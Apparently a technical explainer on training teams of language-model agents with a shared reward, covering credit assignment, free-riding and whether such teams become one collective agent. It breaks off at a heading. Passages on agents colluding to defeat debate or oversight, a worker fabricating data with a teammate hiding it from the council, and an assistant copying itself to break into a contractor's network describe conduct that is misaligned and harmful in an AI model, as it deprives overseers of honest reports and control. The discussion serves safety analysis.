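# Training teams of language-model agents on their collective results

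## What it means to train a team of agents on its shared result

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes, for example, a search query or a line of code, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Since about 2023, developers have had several agents work on one task, usually with one agent planning and the others carrying out the parts. Since late 2024, researchers have also trained such teams by reinforcement learning, scoring the team as a whole. Nobody yet knows how this training affects the agents. It might make many copies of a model behave like one agent with one goal, or it might leave separate agents that work well together.

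### A team at work

Suppose a city council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. One running copy of a model, an *instance*, receives the request and splits it into subtasks on battery prices, the local power grid, maintenance costs, and the experience of cities that have already switched. This instance, the *orchestrator*, starts four more instances, the *workers*, gives each a written brief, waits for their findings and writes the report. In *AOrchestra* (2026), one such system, the orchestrator can work on the task directly, hand a subtask to another agent as it would call a search engine, or finish. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), divides the orchestrator's job more finely, into decisions about when to start a worker, whom to give the work, what to communicate, how to combine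 the results and when to stop.

Each instance has its own *context*, the text it has seen and written so far. The grid worker's context holds its brief, the web pages it opened and its own notes, but not the price worker's notes unless they are sent to it. The team therefore needs a way to decide what each worker sees. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), the orchestrator does this for every subtask by naming the worker and listing the earlier results that go into that worker's context.

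All five instances can run on the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues any text. In that case, the instances differ only in their context, which makes one an orchestrator and another a maintenance specialist.

### From a score to a change in the weights

In reinforcement learning on a single agent, the trainer gives the model the same request several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. A grader (a program, a set of tests or another model) gives every rollout a score, the *reward*. For example, four attempts at the bus report might score 3, 5, 6 and 10 points.

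The trainer then works out each rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to supply the expectation. GRPO, which Zhang finds to be the default in most of the multi-agent work he surveyed, drops that network and compares each rollout with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

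The mean here is 6, so the four attempts stand at −3, −1, 0 and +4 before the division by the standard deviation.

Last comes the update. For every token the model wrote, the trainer shifts the weights so that this token becomes more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Leaving out the limits that real methods put on the size of the step, the change is proportional to

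$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a_t$ for a token, $c_t$ for the context before it and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gave that token. Nothing in the formula checks whether a given token helped. A pointless search in the 10-point attempt gets the same push as the insight that earned the points, and only over many rollouts do useless habits tend to wash out.

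For a team, the rollout contains the text of all five instances, and the reward is one score for the finished report, called a *team reward*. Each sentence counts as output only for the instance that wrote it. When the grid worker sends its findings, the update changes how likely the worker is to write such a message, while the same words in the orchestrator's context are only input. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of one model work as a company of up to nine agents, treats received messages just like web pages or tool results. The sender therefore learns what to send, and the receiver learns what to do with it. Deciding how much of the team reward each of them deserves is a separate problem, called *credit assignment*.

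### Four arrangements

A developer can build a team of agents without training it as a team, by giving each agent instructions such as "you are the grid specialist, report to the coordinator". *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes this as the predominant approach, with the same model used for every agent and a different prompt for each role. Such a team may perform well, but its successes and failures don't change the model's weights, so the next team starts with the same dispositions.

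*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training a small model as a team with training it alone. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of a set of mathematics problems alone and 32.1% as a team of a planner, three workers and a synthesizer that writes the answer. After reinforcement learning in which every role received the score for the final answer, the team solved 55.5%. The same model trained alone solved 49.9%, and copies of it placed in the same team structure, with no further training, matched or beat the team that had trained together. A higher score after team training is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned anything about working as a team.

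Training arrangements differ in whose behaviour the team's result can reach.

| Arrangement | What the trainer updates | What the team's result can change |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a team | Nothing | No agent |
| Orchestrator-only training | The orchestrator's weights | How the orchestrator plans, delegates and combines |
| Joint training, separate weights | One set of weights for each role | Every role, each through its own lessons |
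| Joint training, shared weights | One set of weights for all roles | Every role at once, and the model when it works alone |

Zhang calls training only the orchestrator the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice. Moonshot AI used it for the agent swarm of its model Kimi K2.5. The Conductor, for example, is a language model that learns by reinforcement to write prompts for much larger models, whose weights don't change. The workers in such a team behave differently as training goes on because their briefs improve, but their dispositions stay the same, so a worker would tend to respond to the same brief in the same way before and after training. If training creates any attachment to the team's result, only the orchestrator can have it.

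Joint training removes that limit. What the workers learn spreads to the other agents only if they all have *shared weights*, rather than separate weights for each role (often a small set of extra parameters on top of a common frozen model). Zarov and colleagues compare their single set of weights to a gene pool, because when a specialist role succeeds, training reinforces it in the model that every agent comes from.

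Sharing weights between agents does not clearly produce better teams. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares shared and separate weights on an 8-billion-parameter model, with one role that searches and another that writes the answer. The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the separate versions then overtook it and kept extending their lead. The paper attributes this to specialization and less interference between the two roles' objectives. Its main experiments used a shared model anyway because that takes less computation. If others choose shared weights for the same reason, the practice may well spread regardless of how it affects the agents' behavior.

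Sharing weights and sharing a reward are also independent choices. Zhang describes a method called MATPO in which the planner and worker use the same weights but learn from different advantages. Conversely, a trainer can give one score to agents with separate weights.

### What such a team could become

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a group can be an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts H. D. Lewis's objection, raised shortly after the Second World War, that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for a sum of individual acts. Peter French and other defenders of collective agency answered that a corporation's internal decision structure lets people redescribe what happens inside the corporation as its own intention.

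Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid the dispute with a behavioural test. Under this test, a group is a collective agent when one can predict what it does by assuming that its joint actions are rational and aimed at a goal. The prediction must still hold when someone intervenes on the group's circumstances. It must also rule out some behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.

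Their first example is the actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning. Suppose one action is rewarded 30% of the time and another 70%. The critic is trained only to forecast accurately, so it learns to forecast 0.3 and 0.7. The actor is trained only to get a high forecast, so it picks the second action. If the odds are swapped, the actor switches to the first action once the critic has adjusted. Neither part has the reward as its objective, but modeling the two together as one reward-maximizing agent correctly predicts the choice both times.

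The second example shows that collective agency comes in degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute, and then altered the citizens' preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, treating each country as a single agent cut the error in predicting pollution by 95.0% under a rule that pools everyone's honestly reported preferences, and by 88.6% under a median vote. It made predictions 9.3% worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The citizens were the same throughout, so the decision procedure determined how much a country looked like one agent. The models describe settled behaviour, and the paper states that they do not cover the learning that leads to it.

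This test is a little too generous for teams of language models, because it passes two kinds of team that call for different precautions. In one kind, which we call a *collective optimizer*, each member values the team's result, and that one goal also predicts what the members do in new situations. Suppose the maintenance worker in such a team received an order that would plainly spoil the bus report, in a situation unlike any in training and with no teammate to prompt it. We would expect it to depart from the order for the sake of the report, even if that made its own section worse.

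A team can also pursue one goal through *role-following*, where each instance does what its role and messages ask without representing or valuing the team's goal, much as the critic forecasts and the actor follows the forecast. Replacing the orchestrator with one that has a different goal, such as producing a report that flatters a particular bus manufacturer, would test for this. If the workers serve the new goal as readily as the old one and show no tendency to return to the council's question, the original goal came from the arrangement of roles and the workers did not hold it themselves.

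The instances may instead have separate aims and cooperate when doing so benefits them or someone enforces it, which is called *conditional cooperation*. Separate aims need not come from team training; a prompt can supply them, for instance by telling two copies to represent two different clients. Conditional cooperation can be recognized by its sensitivity to terms. The instances should help less if the penalty for free-riding is removed or if they have reason to doubt that the others will do their share, and they should help more again when the terms improve. In a collective optimizer, help should depend on whether it improves the team's result, regardless of what the helper gains.

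The three are hard to tell apart on ordinary work, because in all of them the grid worker researches the grid. Shared weights can also mislead, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices in similar situations, which can look like a common purpose. The useful evidence comes from unfamiliar situations where the three predictions differ, and from comparison with the same model before team training, since it may already have been helpful, obedient or cautious.

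### What depends on the answer

Developers who cannot read everything their agents do can have some agents check others. Jørgensen and colleagues point to debate, a safety method in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can see the weak points of each. Its guarantees depend on the models being real opponents, and could fail if the two collude towards some aim of their own. Any oversight that relies on one agent having no stake in another's success could fail in the same way.

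If the bus team had a fifth worker whose job was to tell the council about misconduct, and another worker fabricated data that raised the report's score, the fifth worker's response would depend on what kind of agent it was. A role-follower would tell the council because that is its job. It would also stay silent if the orchestrator told it to, so the council would have to worry mainly about who writes the instructions. A conditional cooperator would tell the council if it gained more by doing so than by keeping quiet, which the council can influence. A collective optimizer whose goal is the score is the hard case, because it shares the fabricator's goal and so has the same reason to keep the council from finding out. Replacing the orchestrator would not help much, because every remaining member would still have that goal.

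A similar problem arises in law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. A court would have to decide whether to hold one agent responsible or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their stable, coherent goals, because penalties deter nobody if they fall on the wrong agent, and neither a model nor an instance reliably corresponds to a single set of goals.

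Does training on a team's result select for members that value the result, members that play their roles well, or members that cooperate only while it benefits them? And how soon will the leading developers train whole teams this way, including the worker agents?

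## How one team reward is turned into a learning signal for each agent

A trainer can turn the single reward for the finished report into a training signal for the bus team's five instances in several ways. Some train every instance only to improve the team's result. Others give each instance a separate incentive, sometimes without the trainer intending it. We can work out on paper what each method rewards, before looking at any model.

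### One payoff, separate views

The usual model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of possible world states and a fixed number of agents. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which may show only part of the state, and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. Together, the actions determine the probabilities of the next state and a single reward shared by all the agents. In the bus team, the state includes all the web pages and everyone's notes, an observation is the text that arrives in one instance's context, and an action is a token or a tool call. Zhang extends the model with actions that start and end workers, so the number of agents can change.

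Economists studied the same situation decades earlier. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) introduced the team as an especially simple kind of organisation. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may know different things. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that the model also fits employees who merely behave as if they shared their employer's preferences. A trainer who gives agents a team reward is in a similar position to that employer, because the agents receive the same reward by design but may not share the same interests.

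Coordination can be hard even when all agents share one reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint behaviour for two or more agents with partial views is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The problem is easier for one agent with an equally partial view, and known exact methods solve it in exponential time.

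The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent is told one position on an enormous grid, but not the other's position, and names a tile to put there. The pair loses a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules, so it can be sure of never losing only if both agents follow the same complete and correct tiling. This is a worst case, and real teams settle for good behaviour rather than the best. Still, agents with identical interests can fail simply because neither knows what the other has seen, so a poor joint result is weak evidence that their aims differ.

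### The policy gradient for a team

The simplest way to train on a team reward is to compute one advantage for the rollout and apply it to every token that any member wrote, a *flat advantage*. If all the members run on shared weights, the average update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ raises it fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the current team's rollouts, and $A$ is the advantage of one rollout. The team has $n$ instances, and instance $i$ writes $T_i$ tokens. The remaining symbols carry over from the single-agent formula, with $a_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of instance $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ for its context. The formula is exact if $A$ is the reward minus a fixed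 expectation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each request counts relative to the others.

The double sum comes from the probability of a whole rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens and of everything the outside world did in response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the outside world's terms drop out because they don't depend on the weights. Now number all the tokens in the rollout from 1 to $M$, regardless of who wrote them:

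$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{k=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid c_k)\right]$$

This is the single-agent update from the previous section. The label $i$ no longer appears, and a worker differs from the orchestrator only in its context. A single agent that did the whole job in five separate windows, with no memory between them, would receive the same update for every token.

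Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) carry out the same reduction for their method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. The equivalence holds even without shared weights. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that when separate agents simultaneously follow the gradient of the common payoff, each with respect to its own parameters, they make exactly the changes a central learner would make to the same policies.

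The team still can't do everything that a single agent with a full view could. Peshkin and colleagues give the example of a meal in which one controller picks the drink and another picks the food. The best diet is milk with cereal on most days and vodka with pickles on a few. If each controller picks at random, without a common signal, the meal will sometimes be vodka with cereal. Two workers with the same weights have the same difficulty when they have to agree on one of two equally good data sources. They can send a message or learn a convention, but they can't reliably match random choices without communicating.

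### A private score and a team score

Suppose worker A, which studies battery prices, finds a table that a colleague needs for the section on maintenance. A has time either to finish its own section or to write up the finding for the colleague. A grader accepts or rejects each section, and the team's score is the number of sections accepted. The entries below are averages over many attempts. The last column subtracts the 0.2 that the team would score if A did nothing.

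| A's choice | A's section | Colleague's section | Team's score | Team's score minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish its own part | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share the finding | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the trainer scores A on its own section, A gets 0.6 for finishing and 0.1 for sharing, so it learns to keep findings to itself. If the trainer uses the team's score, A gets 1.0 for sharing and 0.8 for finishing. The last column shows *counterfactual credit*, the team's score minus an estimate of the score without A's contribution. Sharing is also higher there, at 0.8 compared with 0.6 for finishing. The gap is still 0.2 because the trainer has subtracted the same amount from both choices.

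Individual scores therefore change what training pushes A towards. Counterfactual credit changes only the noise in the signal, provided that the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what A did. This condition is easy to break in a team whose members answer each other's messages.

### The cost of a flat advantage

The plain team score already pushes each agent in the right direction on average, so the reason to estimate individual contributions is to reduce noise. For example, if a team's score is the number of its $n$ members that succeed, and each member independently succeeds half the time, then one member's success has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the team's score has a variance of $0.25n$.

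To learn whether one of A's habits helps, training in effect compares the average score of rollouts that contain the habit with the average of those that don't. Over $N$ rollouts, the standard error of such an average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,n}{N}}$$

Over 100 rollouts, the standard error is 0.05 if agent A is scored on its own success, but 0.15 if it is scored on the result of a team of nine. An error of 0.15 is larger than the 0.1 difference made by an improvement in A's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6. Reducing it to 0.05 requires 900 rollouts, each involving the work of all nine agents.

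Sharing weights partly compensates for this noise. When all nine members need to learn the same behavior, each rollout provides nine noisy estimates of the same update, and averaging them roughly offsets the extra noise. Averaging doesn't help this way when only one role needs to learn the behavior.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe the same difficulty from the agent's perspective. If one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a single team reward doesn't show which of them earned it. Moonshot AI kept the workers of its Kimi K2.5 swarm fixed partly for this reason, whereas Zarov and colleagues accepted the noise and trained Avalon-M1 with a flat advantage.

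An older experiment shows how poorly agents can learn from the plain team score. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 20 simple learning agents packed 20 items into as few bins as possible, with each agent choosing the bin for one item. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the plain team score used 7.84 bins on average, and none of their runs came within one bin of the best solution. Agents that had the same team goal but learned from a form of counterfactual credit used 3.32 bins, and 72% of their runs came within one bin of it. Simulated annealing, a standard random search in which no agent learns, used 6.00 bins, so learning from the plain team score was worse than not learning, though the paper attributes this to more careful tuning of the annealing.

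### Estimating what one agent contributed

The credit in the bin-packing experiment is a *difference reward*, a method that goes back to Wolpert and Tumer:

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(d_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone else did, and $d_i$ is a default action that replaces $a_i$. The second term is the same whatever agent $i$ does, so anything agent $i$ does that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward. Subtracting this term removes some of the noise from the other agents' actions, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains. Some noise usually remains. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that private rewards generally can't be both fully aligned with the team's goal and perfectly free of the others' influence for every agent.

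Calculating the second term requires knowing what would have happened, which usually takes a simulator and one extra run for each agent. Someone also has to choose the default. In another experiment, Wolpert and colleagues had 100 agents pick formats for their home music systems. Results were worse when the default was to choose no format than when it was to choose every format, even though both defaults leave the goal unchanged. The title of *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) suggests that researchers are still working on how to choose the default.

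For teams of language models, the hard part is holding the teammates' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed. If the trainer reruns the whole bus team without A, the teammates randomly generate new text, and the difference between the two independent runs' scores is noisier than the original score. Averaging many reruns doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives a better estimate of a constant, the team's expected score without A. To cancel the random variation in the teammates' text, the trainer has to replay what they wrote in the original run.

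But replaying everything violates the condition from the worked example. If A shared its finding and the colleague used it, the colleague's finished section already includes the benefit. Deleting A's work but keeping that section gives a score "without A" of 0.9, so sharing earns A only 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, while finishing earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. These are A's private scores again, so a trainer who meant to reward contributions to the team would teach A to withhold its findings. The trainer can fix this by replaying the teammates that A couldn't have influenced and rerunning those it could, but this takes a lot of compute when every agent reads every other agent's messages.

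Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, replaces the reruns with a second network, the *critic*, which sees the whole state during training and estimates the team's future reward $Q$ for any combination of actions. Instead of a default action, it uses the average over the actions that the agent might have taken:

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the joint action, and $\pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would choose $a_i'$ given its history $h_i$. If A currently finishes and shares equally often, the average is 0.9, and the advantages are −0.1 for finishing and +0.1 for sharing. If A finishes nine times out of ten, the average is 0.82 and the advantages become −0.02 and +0.18, still 0.2 apart. The calculation holds fixed only the actions that the other agents take at the same moment. $Q$ includes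 whatever they do later in response to A, so the colleague's use of the finding still counts.

As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, the trainer may subtract anything that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The reason takes one line. For any such amount $b$, its average contribution to the gradient is

$$b \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

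because the probabilities always add up to one.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles, with one agent controlling each unit. The agents shared weights and received one team reward. The most similar method they compared it with also used a central critic, but subtracted the same expected value for every agent. COMA won 81% of battles against that method's 71% with five marines on each side, 82% against 76% with five wraiths, 87% against 83% with three marines, and 47% against 39% with a mixed group. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case except the wraiths. In the mixed battles, a hand-written rule won 63%, more than either method. The gains are much smaller than in bin packing, which fits the variance calculation, since a team of three to five has less noise to remove than a team of twenty. But the tasks and learning methods also differ, so the comparison is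 only suggestive.

COMA was built for short lists of actions such as "move north" or "attack enemy 3". A worker's report has too many possible texts to enumerate, so a trainer could at best average over a few sampled alternatives. The critic would also have to estimate how much a message will improve the team's result before anyone has acted on it. If its errors are larger for some messages than for others, they bias the gradient.

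*Value factorisation* takes a different route and learns a separate value for each agent's action, such that the separate values combine into the team's. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training fits only the sum of the $Q_i$ to the team reward, and each agent then takes the action with its own highest $Q_i$. Nine agents with ten actions each have a billion joint actions, but the sum uses only 90 separate values for each situation. However, a sum can't represent an action whose value depends on what another agent does. Peshkin and colleagues use a game in which one agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 5 points to the team, and a risky one. On the risky branch, two agents gain 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. If the agents explore at random, the best-fitting sum is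 zero for every combination of actions on the risky branch, so that branch looks worse than the safe one, even though a coordinated pair would earn twice as much there.

QMIX allows more complicated combinations, subject to one restriction:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. This rule allows for tasks where the team scores only if every agent succeeds, which a sum can't represent. It still fails in the matching game, where one agent's better action switches when the other agent changes its choice. Both methods also require agents to compare the values of a manageable list of actions, so they suit game characters better than agents that write prose.

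The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the team's score among its members. It imagines the team assembling one member at a time and averages what agent $i$ adds on arrival over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group that doesn't include agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score that group would reach on its own. Nine agents can form 512 groups, counting the empty one, so in practice a trainer has to sample them.

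The Shapley value is known for fairness, but here it gives A the wrong incentive. Assume that A's own section would do as well without the colleague as with it. If A shares, it adds 0.1 when it arrives before the colleague and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 when it arrives after, which averages 0.45. If A finishes its own part, it adds 0.6 in either order. Shapley credit therefore teaches A to finish its own part, against the team's interest. This happens because Shapley credit includes the order in which A arrives first, where the team's score is just A's private score. A trainer who used Shapley credit as each agent's reward to reduce noise could therefore bring private interests back without realizing it.

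Few language-model teams use any of these methods so far. Of the 84 works Zhang had collected by May 2026, only one explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

### Gains that need two changes at once

Even perfect credit for each agent is limited because it measures only the effect of changing one agent while the others stay the same. In Peshkin and colleagues' game, suppose the second agent picks almost at random on the risky branch. The first agent then does best to take the safe 5 points. Since the team never visits the risky branch, the second agent has no reason to become predictable there. Neither agent can improve the result alone, so the gradient does not change their policies, although both would gain by changing together.

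The decisions of a single orchestrator also interact. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) split the gain from an update into the effects of changing single decisions and the additional effects of changing pairs, triples and larger groups together. The usual training objective includes only the single-decision effects. Its gradient is correct for an infinitely small step, but real steps are larger, and Liu and Xiong prove that ignoring the interactions can lose half of the attainable gain.

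Liu and Xiong then trained an orchestrator over fixed 7-billion-parameter workers, with and without the terms for pairs. On programming tasks, the orchestrator could call a tool that tests and repairs code, which is useless until a program has been written. It used the tool in all four training runs on code with the pair terms, and in none without them. Accuracy was 17.3 points higher with the pair terms on a lengthened version of one programming benchmark and 7.2 points higher on another, but the terms made no difference on a set of mathematics problems. Interactions therefore probably matter on tasks where one agent's work is worthless without another's, which are also the tasks where people have most reason to use a team.

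### Free-riding

People who work for a joint result have a well-known reason to slack. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that a team can't remove it just by dividing up what it produces. Suppose each member chooses an effort $e_i$ that nobody can observe and that costs the member $k_i(e_i)$. The team produces $x$, and member $i$ receives a share $s_i(x)$, with the shares adding up to $x$. The best effort for the team and the effort that the member actually chooses satisfy

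$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = k_i'(e_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = k_i'(e_i)$$

The two agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so that each member receives every extra unit produced in full. But the shares add up to $x$, so the team can hand out each extra unit only once. If nine members share equally, each keeps a ninth of what its effort adds but bears the full cost of that effort. Holmström's solution is an outsider who doesn't have to balance the budget and can, for example, withhold everyone's pay if the output falls short.

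A trainer stands outside the team and can give the full team reward to all nine agents at once, because rewards in training are just numbers and don't have to sum to the team score. Difference rewards don't sum to it either. When A shares its finding, A receives 0.8 and the colleague receives 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, for a total of 1.7 when the team score is 1.0. Shapley credit does sum to the team score, which is why it can't give every agent the full value of what it adds.

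Free-riding in Holmström's sense requires both a divided reward and a private cost. Suppose writing up the finding has a private cost $k$ for A. The team gains 0.2 from it, so A ought to share whenever $k$ is below 0.2, and it does so if it receives the full team reward. If A receives half the reward but bears all of $k$, its share of the gain is only 0.1, so it keeps the finding to itself when $k$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Without the private cost, halving the reward wouldn't change which choice is better. Groves makes the same point about profit-sharing in a model without effort costs, where any positive share makes employees act as a team, although the scheme doesn't distinguish those who performed well from those who didn't.

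A worker that learns from the full team reward can still become idle. Some rollouts in which it does nothing succeed because of its teammates, and the flat advantage, which is the same for every agent, reinforces its idling along with their work. With enough rollouts, training corrects this if the worker's effort affects the score, because rollouts in which it idles do worse on average, but if its effort makes no difference, training doesn't push it to work. An idle worker is therefore not by itself evidence that training has produced an agent with interests of its own.

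Trainers tend to reintroduce individual penalties when they try to save computation. Liu and Xiong subtract a penalty for every call to a worker from the team's shared objective. Penalising each worker only for its own tokens is equivalent as long as no worker's choices affect how much computation the others use. Suppose the grid worker can either summarise its notes, for a penalty of 0.1, or forward them raw, which adds no penalty of its own but adds 0.3 for the orchestrator that reads them. The worker learns to summarise if the penalty is shared, but if penalties are individual it learns to forward the raw notes, unless doing so lowers the report's score by more than the 0.1 it saves.

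Bonuses for individual work have a similar effect. Du and colleagues note that agents learn more easily from individual rewards, but these rewards can also make what is best for each agent bad for the group. Groves describes a manager who can gain by sending false information to headquarters because their pay depends on their own unit. A worker with a bonus for its own section could likewise gain by exaggerating how much the orchestrator should rely on it.

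Suppose A receives the team's score plus $\beta$ times the success of its own section. Sharing is then worth $1.0 + 0.1\beta$ to A and finishing is worth $0.8 + 0.6\beta$, so A switches to finishing once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4. A smaller bonus would not change this choice and might speed up learning, but it would still reverse other choices where the team gains less from sharing than A loses in bonus.

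## The argument that team rewards produce a single collective agent, and the objections

If the trainer avoids private bonuses and penalties, nothing in training pays a worker to put its own section ahead of the report. One could conclude that the copies will come to act as a single agent. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Training makes the team more likely to repeat whatever raises its result.
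2. If all the instances run on the same weights, every one of them inherits each lesson.
3. Training therefore teaches an instance to give up success at its own part whenever the team gains more than the instance loses.
4. The instances keep this disposition in situations unlike those in training.
5. So copies of the model, wherever they meet, act as one agent with one goal.

The first step follows from the mathematics. If the trainer takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, and averages over enough rollouts to estimate it well, the team's expected reward $J$ changes by about

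$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2$$

which is never negative. This covers only what the team does in the situations it trains on, and tells us nothing about why its members do it.

The second step is true by construction as far as the weights go, since there is only one set of them. But a lesson is a change in what the model does in some context, and the instances have different contexts. Suppose the trainer reinforces token $a$ in context $c$, where the grid worker decides to share a finding. To a first approximation, the effect on another token $a'$ in another context $c'$ is

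$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid c') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid c')$$

The product of the two gradients is positive if the two choices depend on the weights in similar ways, and near zero if they depend on different weights. It can also be negative. What the grid worker learns may therefore make the maintenance worker more generous, less generous, or neither, so the effect has to be measured. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals* attributes the weaker results of its shared model partly to interference between the two roles, so the effect is probably not always positive.

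The third step also follows, with one qualification. When worker A shared its finding, its own section's score fell by 0.5 and its colleague's rose by 0.7, so the team reward favoured sharing. But A was never rewarded separately for its own section, so it gave up nothing that it would otherwise have received. Training has taught it to trade one part of a single score against another. The mathematics doesn't show whether A would also give up an individual reward in a new situation.

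The team also has to perform the helpful act by chance before training can reinforce it. Malenfant and Richards study a small grid world in which each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door, and they all earn a larger reward if every door is open. The agents share one key, so they have to drop it for each other after using it. None of them can see or infer when another agent drops the key, which makes it hard to tell which act earned the larger reward.

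The last two steps are empirical. The fifth is also a stronger claim than the fourth, because an agent could keep cooperating in a new situation out of habit, or because it follows a rule about obeying messages, without sharing a goal with anyone.

### Earlier statements of the question

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, drew much of the relevant distinction before anyone trained language models this way. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes ways that many parts working together could form one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work. One is a single AGI whose modules an optimiser trains together on one objective. Another is a *collective AGI*, made of similar and individually capable members that train separately and cooperate because it suits each of them. Ngo expected the collective to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent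 single system, because its members might want different things, but he thought competition between them could still push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

A jointly trained team falls between Ngo's two cases. Its instances are similar and can each do a whole job, like the members of his collective, but the trainer optimises them centrally on one score, like the modules of his single AGI. His reason for expecting weaker goals therefore applies much less, because a pure team reward gives the members no differing goals to pursue. Ngo also doubted that developers could easily retrain a collective on a joint task. If one agent's attempt at a new skill disrupts the others, the team's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying. Developers have since trained teams of language models on one score despite this difficulty.

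In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo added that developers would have strong reasons to run many copies of an AGI as a collective. Replying to a reader, he said that someone might trust one copy not to work against them but not trust a thousand copies working together. He did not think at the time that this should change alignment research much.

*Collective Identity* (2023), a forum post written in connection with the research programme AI Safety Camp, asks whether training can produce a single collective agent. Its example is a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save the troop. The soldier may be an altruist who values the others' safety and works out, as an individual, what that requires. Or the troop may be the better unit of explanation, in which case it protects itself by losing a part, and the soldier doesn't reason as an individual. The post expresses the hope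 of training models to identify with a system made up of a human and an AI, so that a model has no separate values to defend against its user.

One reader replied that multi-agent reinforcement learning probably produces collective identity already. The reader suggested a training set-up in which a person and a model take turns on a task, such as writing a strategy for a start-up, and a reward model scores the pair's final answer. The reader also warned that an ant colony behaves as a single unit even though each ant probably has no model of the colony.

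### The analogy with kin selection

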